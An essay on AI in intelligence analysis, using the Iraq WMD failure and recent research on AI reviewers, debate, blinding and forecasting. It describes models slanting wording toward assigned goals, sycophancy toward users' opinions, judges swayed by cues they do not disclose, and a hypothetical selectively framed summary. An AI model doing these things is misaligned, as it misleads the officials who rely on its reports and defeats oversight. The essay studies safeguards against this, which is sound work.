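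Accuracy and calibration can be measured only after the outcomes are known. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. One way to measure it is to collect all the judgments a system called "very likely" and count how many came true. On ODNI's scale, between 80% and 95% of them should. Suppose 35 out of 50 came true, or 70%. The system looks overconfident, but the margin of error is about 13 points, so its true rate could still be just above 80%. With 140 out of 200, the margin falls to about 6 points and the overconfidence is clear. Few agencies could soon collect 200 such judgments with known outcomes.

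Palmieri and colleagues combine these requirements in their July 2026 review of 74 studies, mostly on AI for open-source intelligence and cyber investigations. They distinguish drafting a report, which models can do, from "verified intelligence production", in which every claim is traceable to a source, confidence levels are calibrated, the text shows where sources disagree, and an analyst checks for errors and deliberate deception. None of the studies showed an AI system fully meeting this standard. Only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system made things up. The rate was 4%, for the system with 96% citation accuracy.

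This finding reflects a lack of testing more than a proven inability. An AI could never meet the standard alone, because the standard includes a human check. Some of the evidence also comes from old models. The review relies heavily on *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two specially trained models on the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts. All four are far behind today's best models. They struggled to identify attackers' techniques but were notably better at explaining how an incident had happened. Newer models would probably do better, but someone still has to test whether they meet the whole standard.

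### Reports that only look compliant

A more serious objection is that a model can pass every check even when the request has determined its conclusion. Suppose a file contains twelve reports on the aluminium tubes, nine pointing to rockets and three to centrifuges. An official asks for help showing that the tubes are for centrifuges. The model cites the three reports accurately, writes "likely", and adds a paragraph that mentions rockets and dismisses them. Every citation supports its claim, the probability word is an approved one, and the alternative has its own heading. The Melbourne graders already suspected that the ODNI scale rewarded human writers for similar work.

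*JANUS* (2026) measured a similar slant in two small models. It compared sentences with the facts behind them to see whether the wording favoured a goal the researchers had assigned. Both models slanted their wording toward the goal, according to each of the two AI reviewers that scored it. One reviewer's labels matched a manual check in 79 of 100 sampled cases. An AI reviewer that has the facts to compare with the text can therefore detect much of this slant, which a check of citations alone would miss.

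Requiring the model to record its reasoning is a weaker safeguard. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes such records, acknowledges that a model may invent a coherent story after the fact or fill in the required fields with plausible but empty remarks. It compares the records to doctors' case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful. The comparison is fair for tracing ordinary mistakes, but less reassuring for finding out whether the user's wishes determined the answer.

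The wording of a request can also sway the reviewer. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models opposite questions about the same material, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it was not truthful. A consistent reviewer should answer yes to one and no to the other. All 14 sometimes contradicted themselves, from 5.7% of the time for GPT-5-mini to 66% for the smallest model. Meta's Llama models tended to answer yes to both questions, while OpenAI's tended to answer no to both. Some of these contradictions, especially in small models, may come from trouble with the word "not". The experiment also didn't test what happens when the reviewer knows which verdict someone wants. But the results suggest the simple precaution of asking every important question both ways and sending contradictory answers to a person.

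Other background information can affect a reviewer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when they saw an earlier score and details of a revision. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that irrelevant cues, such as where a text came from, often changed the verdicts of somewhat older models. The models rarely mentioned these cues in their explanations, so a supervisor who read the explanations would usually not have known that the cues had an effect.

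An agency could avoid part of this problem by giving the reviewer the evidence but not the request. A program would remove the official's wording, the names of the writer and the consumer, and any previous grade. It would then give the reviewer the whole file and a neutral question, such as "What are these tubes for?" The reviewer would write its own answer before seeing the draft. In the invented example, the reviewer should then notice the nine missing reports.

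*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) provides some indirect support. The researchers had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when given no source for a statement, but less so when told it came from another AI or a person of a particular nationality. This shows that hiding information can make reviewers more consistent, though the study hid the supposed author, not a requester's wishes. Close agreement also doesn't mean the models were right.

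A reviewer that doesn't know the request can still fail if the writing model chose the evidence in the file, because the nine reports on rockets might be missing. Someone else, or a separate search, has to assemble the evidence. The reviewer may also share the writer's mistaken beliefs, particularly if both are versions of the same model. And it can't judge whether the report meets the consumer's needs, so a person or another reviewer has to grade relevance.

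An agency could test the arrangement before relying on it. A model would write pairs of drafts from the same files, one for a user who wants a yes and one for a user who wants a no, and the reviewer would check both. If the reviewer approved two drafts that firmly contradicted each other, at least one approval would be wrong. The agency could count these cases without knowing the true answer.

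## Do competing hypotheses, assigned dissent and hidden preferences make AI analysis more independent?

Besides having reviewers reject slanted drafts, an agency could try to make the model reason more independently from the start. It could have the model use the structured techniques that human analysts learn, hide the consumer's preferences from it, or assign another model to argue against it. Researchers tested versions of all three in 2025 and 2026, though rarely on material resembling an intelligence file.

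### Structured techniques

The closest test of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is HypoArena, which Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Before the Action*. They took 988 finished documents, such as accident reports, financial analyses and scientific papers, and had AI agents strip out the conclusions. A model received the remaining facts and had to propose explanations worth investigating, with support for each. Fifteen models did this once directly and once with a library of 12 techniques adapted from a handbook Heuer co-wrote. The library included ACH, brainstorming and building a chronology. Each model chose which techniques to use, so the results don't isolate the effect of ACH.

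Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers converted the wins and losses into chess-style ratings. Without the techniques, the models' ratings ranged from 1,308 to 1,645. With them, nine models' ratings rose and six fell. Kimi K2.5, initially the weakest, gained 88 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, initially almost the best, lost 58. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and a model's initial strength did not predict whether it would benefit.

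But the published ratings differ sharply by subject:

| Subjects | Explanations allowed | Models that improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, machine learning, social science | One | 3 of 15 | −25 points |
| Company finances, computer failures, accidents | Any number | 11 of 15 | +25 points |

The lower row is mildly encouraging, because intelligence work is more like investigating an accident than proposing a single scientific conjecture. The techniques may help mainly when the model can report all the possibilities it has found. Zhong and colleagues noticed that some models worked out several explanations but left most of them out of the final answer. British analysts using ACH made a similar mistake when their conclusions did not match their own matrices. Software could at least check that every hypothesis in a model's working also appears in its report.

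The ratings measure which explanations the AI judge preferred, not which were true. Human experts ranked the models in almost the same order as the judge overall, but agreed with it much less on biomedicine.

The judge also scored each answer from 1 to 5 on up to six qualities, but these scores barely separated the models. In every subject, the models' averages were within one point of each other. In the scientific subjects, at least 95% of scores were 4 or higher. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58 rating points, but its score fell only from 4.61 to 4.53. An agency that had an AI reviewer grade each report separately, as ODNI's human graders do, might conclude that nearly all were good. It would learn more by having the reviewer compare two drafts on the same question, although the better draft could still be bad.

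### Looking for contrary evidence

ACH also requires analysts to try to disprove their hypotheses. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this without being told. They used the kind of number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths gave to people, but let the model choose its own tests. Suppose a model sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses that all the numbers must be even. It can test 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 3, 5, 7, which doesn't. If the real rule is that the numbers must increase, both sets will pass, but only the second will show that the guess is wrong.

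The researchers tested eleven model set-ups, six of which reasoned step by step before answering. All eleven mostly chose tests that fitted their guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful, found the rule in 73% of games and ran about two tests that did not fit its guess for every three that did. The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to take a property of the last example and test the opposite. The second was to find two rules at once, one for the sets that passed and one for those that failed.

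| Instruction | Rules found, step-by-step reasoning | Rules found, no such reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% |
| Test the opposite | 55% | 25% |
| Find both rules | 57% | 13% |

The instructions clearly helped the models that reasoned, while the results for the others were mixed. Training can also teach models some of this habit. The researchers trained Qwen models on tests that the models had proposed when told to try the opposite. The trained models then did better even without the instruction, on number puzzles and on a different puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. The smaller trained model solved 60% of one set of hard mathematics problems when given up to five more attempts, compared with 33% before training, but the larger one improved little.

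These results are better than those from human trials of ACH, but the puzzle is much easier than intelligence work because the player gets an immediate, truthful answer to every test. Jhaveri and colleagues also acknowledge that a test that fits the guess can be useful. If the real rule is narrower than the guess, such a test can expose the error.

One way to challenge the tanker truck evidence in 2002 would have been to look for the same trucks at depots with no link to chemical weapons. An AI agent with access to the image archive could run many such checks quickly. But it could check only the places the satellites had photographed, and they had concentrated on suspected weapons sites.

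### Debates between copies of one model

The simplest way to give a model a critic is to run another copy of it. In a typical debate, several copies answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies debate multiple-choice questions for three rounds. In 6,525 debates between copies of open models, mostly small ones, the majority answer changed from wrong to right 804 times and from right to wrong 251 times. Debate therefore raised accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points.

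Much of that gain may come from a second try. In a follow-up, the researchers had each copy revise its answer without seeing the others. Revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate, mainly because it left more ties. When the researchers gave ties partial credit, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) got a worse result for debate, using teams of ten copies of a small model. Copies that revised their answers alone were at least as accurate and used less than half as much text. In debate, copies adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. In the worst case, the rate at which at least one copy solved a problem was 32 percentage points higher than the team's accuracy, because the majority outvoted the copies that were right.

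Prompting models to put correct answers ahead of agreement may not stop them from abandoning correct answers in a debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), such a prompt did not reduce switches from right to wrong. The design of the debate seems to matter more. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that groups of three kept correct answers better than pairs did, and that adding a judge helped the pairs.

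Debaters can also argue without reconsidering anything. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss political and social questions. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, but in only 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet in every arrangement, they kept their initial option more than 90% of the time. These questions had no correct answer, so keeping an opinion was not a mistake. But a heated exchange between two models would give a supervisor little reason to think that either had changed its analysis.

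Something similar happened in Nemeth's experiments, where people facing an assigned devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their own view. People also struggle to argue for things they don't believe, according to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), and models similarly don't always keep to an assigned role. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) found that two of six model families could not sustain an adversarial character. *When Roles Fail* (2026) found that models assigned to defend a political statement sometimes abandoned or reversed the role when a fact contradicted the statement, while models assigned to criticise kept to their role more consistently.

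This difference matters for intelligence because a devil's advocate has to argue for an alternative as well as attack the prevailing judgment. In 2002, that would have meant arguing that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, despite a file full of reports to the contrary, some of them false. A model might attack the draft competently but then stop arguing for the alternative.

### A critic that makes different mistakes

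A critic is useful only to the extent that it notices what the writer missed. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 judgments wrong, and a critic catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. If the critic shares none of the model's blind spots, four errors remain. If it shares the blind spots behind half the errors, it misses those ten and two of the other ten, so twelve remain.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' errors overlap. They gave models 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already assessed, with a fixed set of evidence for each. In an arrangement they called a Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger each proposed quotations for or against the claim. Software checked that the quotations were real, and an auditor then judged what each one showed without knowing which side it was supposed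 to support. The Tribunal reached a verdict only if the auditor's reading matched the proposer's and satisfied further rules.

| Procedure, using one small model throughout | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One reading | 186 |
| Majority of five readings, with the evidence reordered | 196 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 |
| One reading, which the Tribunal can overrule | 195 |

The Tribunal did badly alone because it declined to decide almost half the claims. When it could overrule a single reading, it did about as well as five readings by the same model, with a similar amount of computation. An agency that wants only accuracy could therefore skip assigning roles. The Tribunal does leave a record of the quotations behind each verdict, but the record can mislead. In one test the researchers removed the relevant evidence, and the Tribunal still reached verdicts on 38 claims. One claim was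 that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The advocate, challenger and auditor, all the same model, agreed that a passage about a prank website called React 365 proved the claim false.

Using a larger or unrelated auditor did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable overall, although a larger one did reject the React 365 quotation. When each judged alone, Google's Gemma and a similarly large Qwen model from Alibaba were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors overlapped more than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The larger models often answered that there was not enough information where the fact-checkers had reached a verdict, and this shared caution probably explains much of the overlap. Such caution might sometimes be right in intelligence work.

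Other research suggests that the problem is general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. An agency that buys models from several companies, as the CIA plans to, would therefore have to measure whether the models make different mistakes on its own kind of work. In the fact-checking experiment, the most useful combination paired a cautious model with a more decisive one. It raised the cautious model's score from 156 to 186, which was only as high as the decisive model scored alone.

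A critic can still be better than none. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined AI judges that had to decide whether another model's answer was correct. Judges that heard only from a model defending the answer tended to accept a plausible but wrong account. The paper concludes that critics need to find more real flaws without inventing objections, and that judges should check objections instead of just believing them. An official who receives a draft and a fluent justification from the same model is in much the same position as those judges.

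### AI critics in human groups

An AI devil's advocate could also challenge people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three had to choose the best job candidate, but each member had some information that the others lacked. Without help, 32.6% of the groups agreed on the right candidate. With an AI that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate, 56.5% did. The AI didn't know the right answer. The experiment didn't test the devil's advocacy separately from the AI's other two roles, so its contribution is unknown.

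A larger experiment was less encouraging. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 281 groups that did a similar task, some with GPT-4o as a facilitator. GPT-4o got people to share more information, but neither it nor human facilitators had a significant effect on the groups' decisions.

AI critics may also make it easier for people to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing, although its effect on decisions was subtle. Israel's devil's advocate unit had to criticise colleagues whose cooperation it needed. An AI has no such relationships to protect and could raise an unpopular objection before a junior analyst has to. An agency could also make the model that writes the assessment answer every objection, though someone would still have to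 check that the answers were serious.

### Hiding what the consumer wants

Particle physicists often hide a result from themselves until they have settled how to analyse the data. For example, they may have software add a secret number to a measurement and remove it only afterwards. This stops them from adjusting the method until the answer looks right. Some forensic laboratories likewise keep irrelevant details, such as a suspect's confession, from the examiner who compares the fingerprints.

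A program could remove every preference cue from a request before it reaches a language model. "I need to show that these tubes are for centrifuges" would become "What are these tubes for?" The program would also withhold stored notes on the user's opinions. This would probably remove little useful evidence. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), users' opinions led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. It hardly mattered whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, so the models were evidently not treating the opinions as expert testimony.

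Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of blinding. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, and gave the model both sides of each, keeping the text the same but switching which side was the user's. They measured the model's lean in log-odds, where zero means the switch made no difference. GPT-4.1 leaned toward the user by an average of 9.3. It still leaned toward the user when told to disregard who the user was, or to imagine not knowing. When told not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and leaned 5.9 against the user.

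The researchers then asked a fresh copy of the model about the same dispute, with the sides labelled only by letters, and showed the original model the copy's answer. GPT-4.1 followed that answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't, so it still leaned towards the user, but much less than before. An agency should therefore put the blinded copy's answer into the assessment without first passing it through a model that knows what the user wants.

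The program also has to remove the cues before the model reads them. In a related test, Christian and Mazor showed a model a full description of a person, then a version without race and gender, and asked it to consider only the second. Its answers differed more from those of a truly blinded copy than they did without any intervention. An agency also can't rely on the model to do the blinding. Models that were allowed to consult a fresh copy seldom did so in the disputes, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed. GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen model in these tests are far behind today's best models, which may follow such instructions better.

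Even so, blinding is much easier with AI than with people. No agency could have kept its analysts in 2002 from knowing that war was approaching, but it can start a model with no memory of earlier conversations. But a model that could search the news in September 2002 would still have found Cheney's speech from the month before. The question itself can also reveal the preference. In 2025 the White House's question about Venezuela closely matched the wording of the law it wanted to use, and a program that looked only for phrases such as "I need to show" would have missed it.

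### What a blinded analyst may need to know

ICD 203 requires analysis to be relevant to the consumer, and a model given no information about the consumer may answer the wrong question. A commander deciding whether to board a ship needs to know what the cargo is, what else it could be and whether anyone can check before the ship reaches port. A model that isn't told about that decision might write mostly about the ship's owners. The disputes in Christian and Mazor's experiment required only a choice between two sides, so the experiment can't show how much usefulness an agency would lose by hiding the consumer's purpose from a model.

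The agency could often tell the model what the answer is for without revealing which answer it prefers. For example, it could write "The commander must decide by dawn whether to board" instead of "We need grounds to board." Even the first wording may hint at a preference, because a model may infer that a commander who is considering boarding already suspects something.

For important questions, the agency could divide the work between two models. A blinded model would write the findings, alternatives and probabilities. A second model, given details of the consumer's situation, would turn them into a report, and software would flag any probability that had changed. The report could still mislead through emphasis or tone, so a reviewer would have to compare it with the first model's text.

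This arrangement would also let the report address what the reader already believes. An official convinced that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges would have needed a careful explanation of why they matched an existing rocket and what the Army's specialists had not known. A model without information about the reader might have covered both points in a single line.

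## How would errors in AI-written assessments come to light?

Even an agency that hides its consumers' preferences from its models and checks every draft will publish some false assessments, so it also needs a way to discover them afterwards. UN inspectors had evidence against the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons within months, but American investigators did not confirm the error until 2004, the year after the invasion.

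### Four months of inspections

The inspectors began work in Iraq on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, just before the war. UNMOVIC, the successor to the UN inspection body of the 1990s, looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles, and the IAEA looked for a nuclear programme. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives their final totals.

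| | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 731 | 237 |
| Sites visited | 411 | 148 |
| Sites new to inspectors | 88 | 27 |
| Main result | No stockpiles and no mobile factories | No evidence of a nuclear weapons programme |

The inspectors did find violations. UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of 72 banned missiles, and discovered 231 illegal missile engines and 14 empty rocket warheads that could have carried chemical agents. It also could not confirm that Iraq had destroyed all its old weapons. Inspectors held only 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested with Iraqi scientists, and had to leave before questioning some of the people who had helped destroy Iraq's anthrax.

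The nuclear inspectors were more certain. Robert Kelley, who led analysis for the IAEA's team, writes in *Twenty years ago in Iraq* that by early 2003 the inspectors knew "at a very high level of confidence" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons effort. They had studied Iraq's rocket programme, from purchase records to stockpiles, and established that the aluminium tubes were for rockets. The IAEA also told the Security Council that industrial capacity had deteriorated substantially at most Iraqi sites, which would have made a nuclear programme harder to restart.

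Kelley claims that the IAEA and UNMOVIC inspectors both got it "almost perfectly right". That is fair to the IAEA but generous to UNMOVIC, which never concluded that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 14 February that his inspectors had so far found no such weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions.

### How officials explained the results away

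On 15 January 2003, after six weeks of inspections, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the lack of new evidence "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's noncooperation", RFE/RL (2003) reported. He also suggested that Iraq might be learning in advance where inspectors were going. Inspectors could check that suggestion, and UNMOVIC (2003) reported no convincing evidence for it. Iraq had given prompt access in virtually every case. On 7 March Blix said that his teams could inspect without notice all over the country, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Sir John Chilcot's investigation of British policy.

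Kelley writes that the inspectors' findings were not reaching American policymakers. A contact at the US mission in Vienna advised him to give up, because "they don't want to hear what you have to say". Kelley is defending his own team's work, but British records show similar neglect. On 3 January, John Scarlett, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), and Blair's foreign policy adviser discussed which of the committee's standing judgments needed retesting, but did not include those on Iraq's weapons. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* concludes that Blix's report of 7 March "should certainly have prompted a review".

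Tim Dowse, then head of non-proliferation at the British Foreign Office, told the Iraq Inquiry that officials had not felt the need for a reassessment because every few days they received minor reports of Iraqis hiding things. He conceded that the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) might have found these reports weak if it had examined them properly, but together they reinforced the belief that the weapons were there. On 18 March 2003 Tony Blair told Parliament it was "palpably absurd" to claim that Saddam Hussein had destroyed them. The Inquiry found that neither the JIC nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that he had.

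### Ground truth after the war

The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for about 15 months with some 1,200 inspectors, according to Salon (2004). Kelley puts the cost at a billion dollars. David Kay, the group's first leader, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". His successor, Charles Duelfer, presented its final report on 6 October 2004, two years after the estimate and more than 18 months after the invasion. Duelfer said American analysts had lacked "ground truth", according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004). Ground truth means the facts against which someone can eventually check a judgment.

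Agencies rarely get this much evidence about whether an assessment was right. The Iraq Survey Group could visit any site and question captured officials because the United States had occupied the country. Without the war, the agencies might still believe that Saddam Hussein had kept his weapons stocks, and nobody could have proved them wrong.

### Scoring outcomes

Reviewers who grade reports against ICD 203 score the process, meaning how analysts handled sources, uncertainty and alternatives. An agency can instead score outcomes by recording analysts' judgments and later checking whether they were right. The table draws on *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, in which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers compare the incentives under each approach.

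| | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts must defend | Their methods | Their accuracy |
| When a grader can judge | As soon as the report is finished | After the facts are known, if they ever are |
| Main unfairness | Careful analysts who are repeatedly wrong do well | Careful analysts suffer for events nobody could foresee |
| How people game it | Rituals that make the work look rigorous | Easy questions, and excuses such as "almost right" or "just off on timing" |

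The food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. Managers gamed this rule by changing the dates of shipments and paying early for services, which produced steady growth at a cost to the company. An intelligence manager could similarly raise an office's score by choosing easy questions.

Outcome scoring can also expose analysts who exaggerate a threat because they think missing it would be worse than overstating it. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue that analysts should report honest probabilities and let elected officials decide how much risk to accept.

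A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An analyst who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% averages 0.25.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made over about six years. The analysts attached numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts, and outside experts determined what had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. But the analysts were too cautious, especially on questions that were hard or mattered more to policymakers. A reader could have improved the forecasts by treating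 75% as 90% and 25% as 10%. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), again found very good calibration and too little confidence.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, praised the 2014 study but questioned how hard the forecasts were. 96% of them covered less than a year, and over half had almost perfect scores. A weather forecaster in Phoenix, where the weather seldom changes, can get an excellent Brier score with little skill. They also pointed out that an analyst whose only mistake was missing World War III could still have the best average score in the world.

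The more important limit for Iraq is that the Canadian researchers scored only about 39% of the 3,881 judgments they started with. They excluded conditional forecasts, explanations of current or past events, and many forecasts that were too vague to check. "Iraq has chemical weapons" is a claim about a hidden fact in the present, so they probably would not have scored it. An agency could therefore have an excellent forecasting record and still be wrong about Iraq's weapons. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most agencies lack even that record because they do not track their forecasts.

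### What AI changes

An agency can test an AI system on thousands of questions with known answers before anyone relies on it. If 70% of 2,000 events that the system called "very likely" came true, the margin of error would be only about two points, so bad luck could not explain the shortfall. The events must have happened after the system's training data ends, and the system must not be able to look them up. The agency would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

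AI forecasting has improved quickly. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, a 2024 study, combined the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 questions and found that together they rivalled a crowd of human forecasters. But their combined Brier score was 0.20, not much better than always forecasting 50%, and all the models are now long out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing comparison called ForecastBench. In October 2025 it reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, still beat the best language model it had tested. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

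Even a system that beat every superforecaster might do badly at judging whether a country has hidden weapons. Forecasting tests use questions that public information can settle, usually within months. Few involve a government that forges documents or a source who lies. The questions are also worded neutrally, so a good score does not rule out a bias toward the answer the user wants.

A good average score can hide the failures that matter. Suppose a system has an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.08 on 990 ordinary questions, but gives the wrong answer a probability of 80% on ten questions about secret programmes. Its average rises only to 0.086. An agency would need to score those ten separately, but it would have trouble finding enough such questions. It can't use the best-known cases, because the outcome of the search in Iraq is in every current model's training data.

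The agency could ask the system for predictions that follow from its judgment. In November 2002, an assessment that Iraq had mobile factories could have included the probability that inspectors would find one by March. An empty search would then have been harder to explain away. But a system would have predicted that inspectors would find nothing whether it had concluded that Iraq would hide the factories perfectly or that there were none. The prediction would have scored well either way, and the agency would still not have known which conclusion to believe.

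### Do people correct flawed measures?

Paul Christiano, who researches how to align AI systems with human intentions, warns of a broader danger in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He argues that AI systems will be best at achieving goals that people can easily measure. It is easier, for instance, to measure whether a report made an official feel less uncertain than whether it improved the official's knowledge of the world. Christiano fears that institutions will increasingly guide their decisions by measures that look good but no longer match reality. He expects people to notice the early problems and improve the measures, but thinks this will get harder as the systems become too complex for people to understand.

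A more hopeful view is that serious failures are visible and make people fix the measures. The Iraq case partly supports this. Nobody could hide the absence of weapons from an occupying army, the press and several official inquiries. The WMD Commission made 74 recommendations, and the agencies adopted common standards for analysis.

But an earlier correction had helped cause the Iraq error, because the agencies had resolved after the Gulf War not to underestimate Iraq again. Tetlock and Mellers argue in their 2011 article that blame often leads agencies to overcorrect. After missing a threat, an agency gives warnings on weaker evidence. When critics then attack it for false alarms, it demands stronger evidence and becomes more likely to miss the next threat.

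Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 countries have secret weapons programmes. A cautious agency detects ten and wrongly accuses four innocent countries. After criticism for the ten it missed, it lowers its threshold, detects 16 and wrongly accuses 17. It is no better at telling guilty countries from innocent ones. Detecting 16 while still wrongly accusing only four would be an improvement, but an inquiry into one notorious mistake can't show whether that has happened.

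Inquiries can also draw the wrong lessons. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* notes that in other complex fields, experts who review their own work without measuring results often reach conclusions that are measurably wrong. The standards adopted after Iraq have a related weakness, because ODNI's graders do not routinely score accuracy. Mandel and Tetlock worry that warnings against overconfidence make analysts too timid. The Canadian analysts' underconfidence fits that worry, but there is no comparable record from before 2003 to show whether the Iraq failure contributed to it.

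A visible failure can make institutions change their rules, as the hopeful view holds, but the Iraq case does not show that the new rules make assessments more accurate. The failure also became visible only through a war. Christiano's fear is most plausible for judgments that nobody will ever be able to check, which probably include much of what agencies write about secret programmes.

Errors are more likely to go unnoticed if AI also writes the reports that would reveal them. Suppose that in March 2003 a language model had summarised almost 1,000 inspections for officials who expected to hear about concealment. It could have reported that inspectors had caught Iraq with illegal missile engines, undeclared chemical warheads and modified spray tanks, and had obtained only 14 of 54 private interviews. Or it could have reported that inspectors had prompt access almost everywhere and found no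 chemical or biological weapons, no mobile factories and no nuclear programme. Every statement in both summaries would have been accurate, but only the second would have given officials a reason to reopen the estimate.

If the same model had also written the original estimate and later drafted the inquiry into it, its mistake could have survived all three stages. In the case of the Chinese ship, people examined the report beforehand and stopped the operation. An agency that also used AI for that last check would need to know that the checking model did not make the same mistake as the model that wrote the report.

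People could still check some of a model's summaries against the original inspection reports. If the model had distorted one in ten summaries, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one distorted summary. But this check would not catch a model that summarised each inspection fairly and then included only the suspicious findings in its report to the president. Someone would have to compare that report with the full set of summaries.
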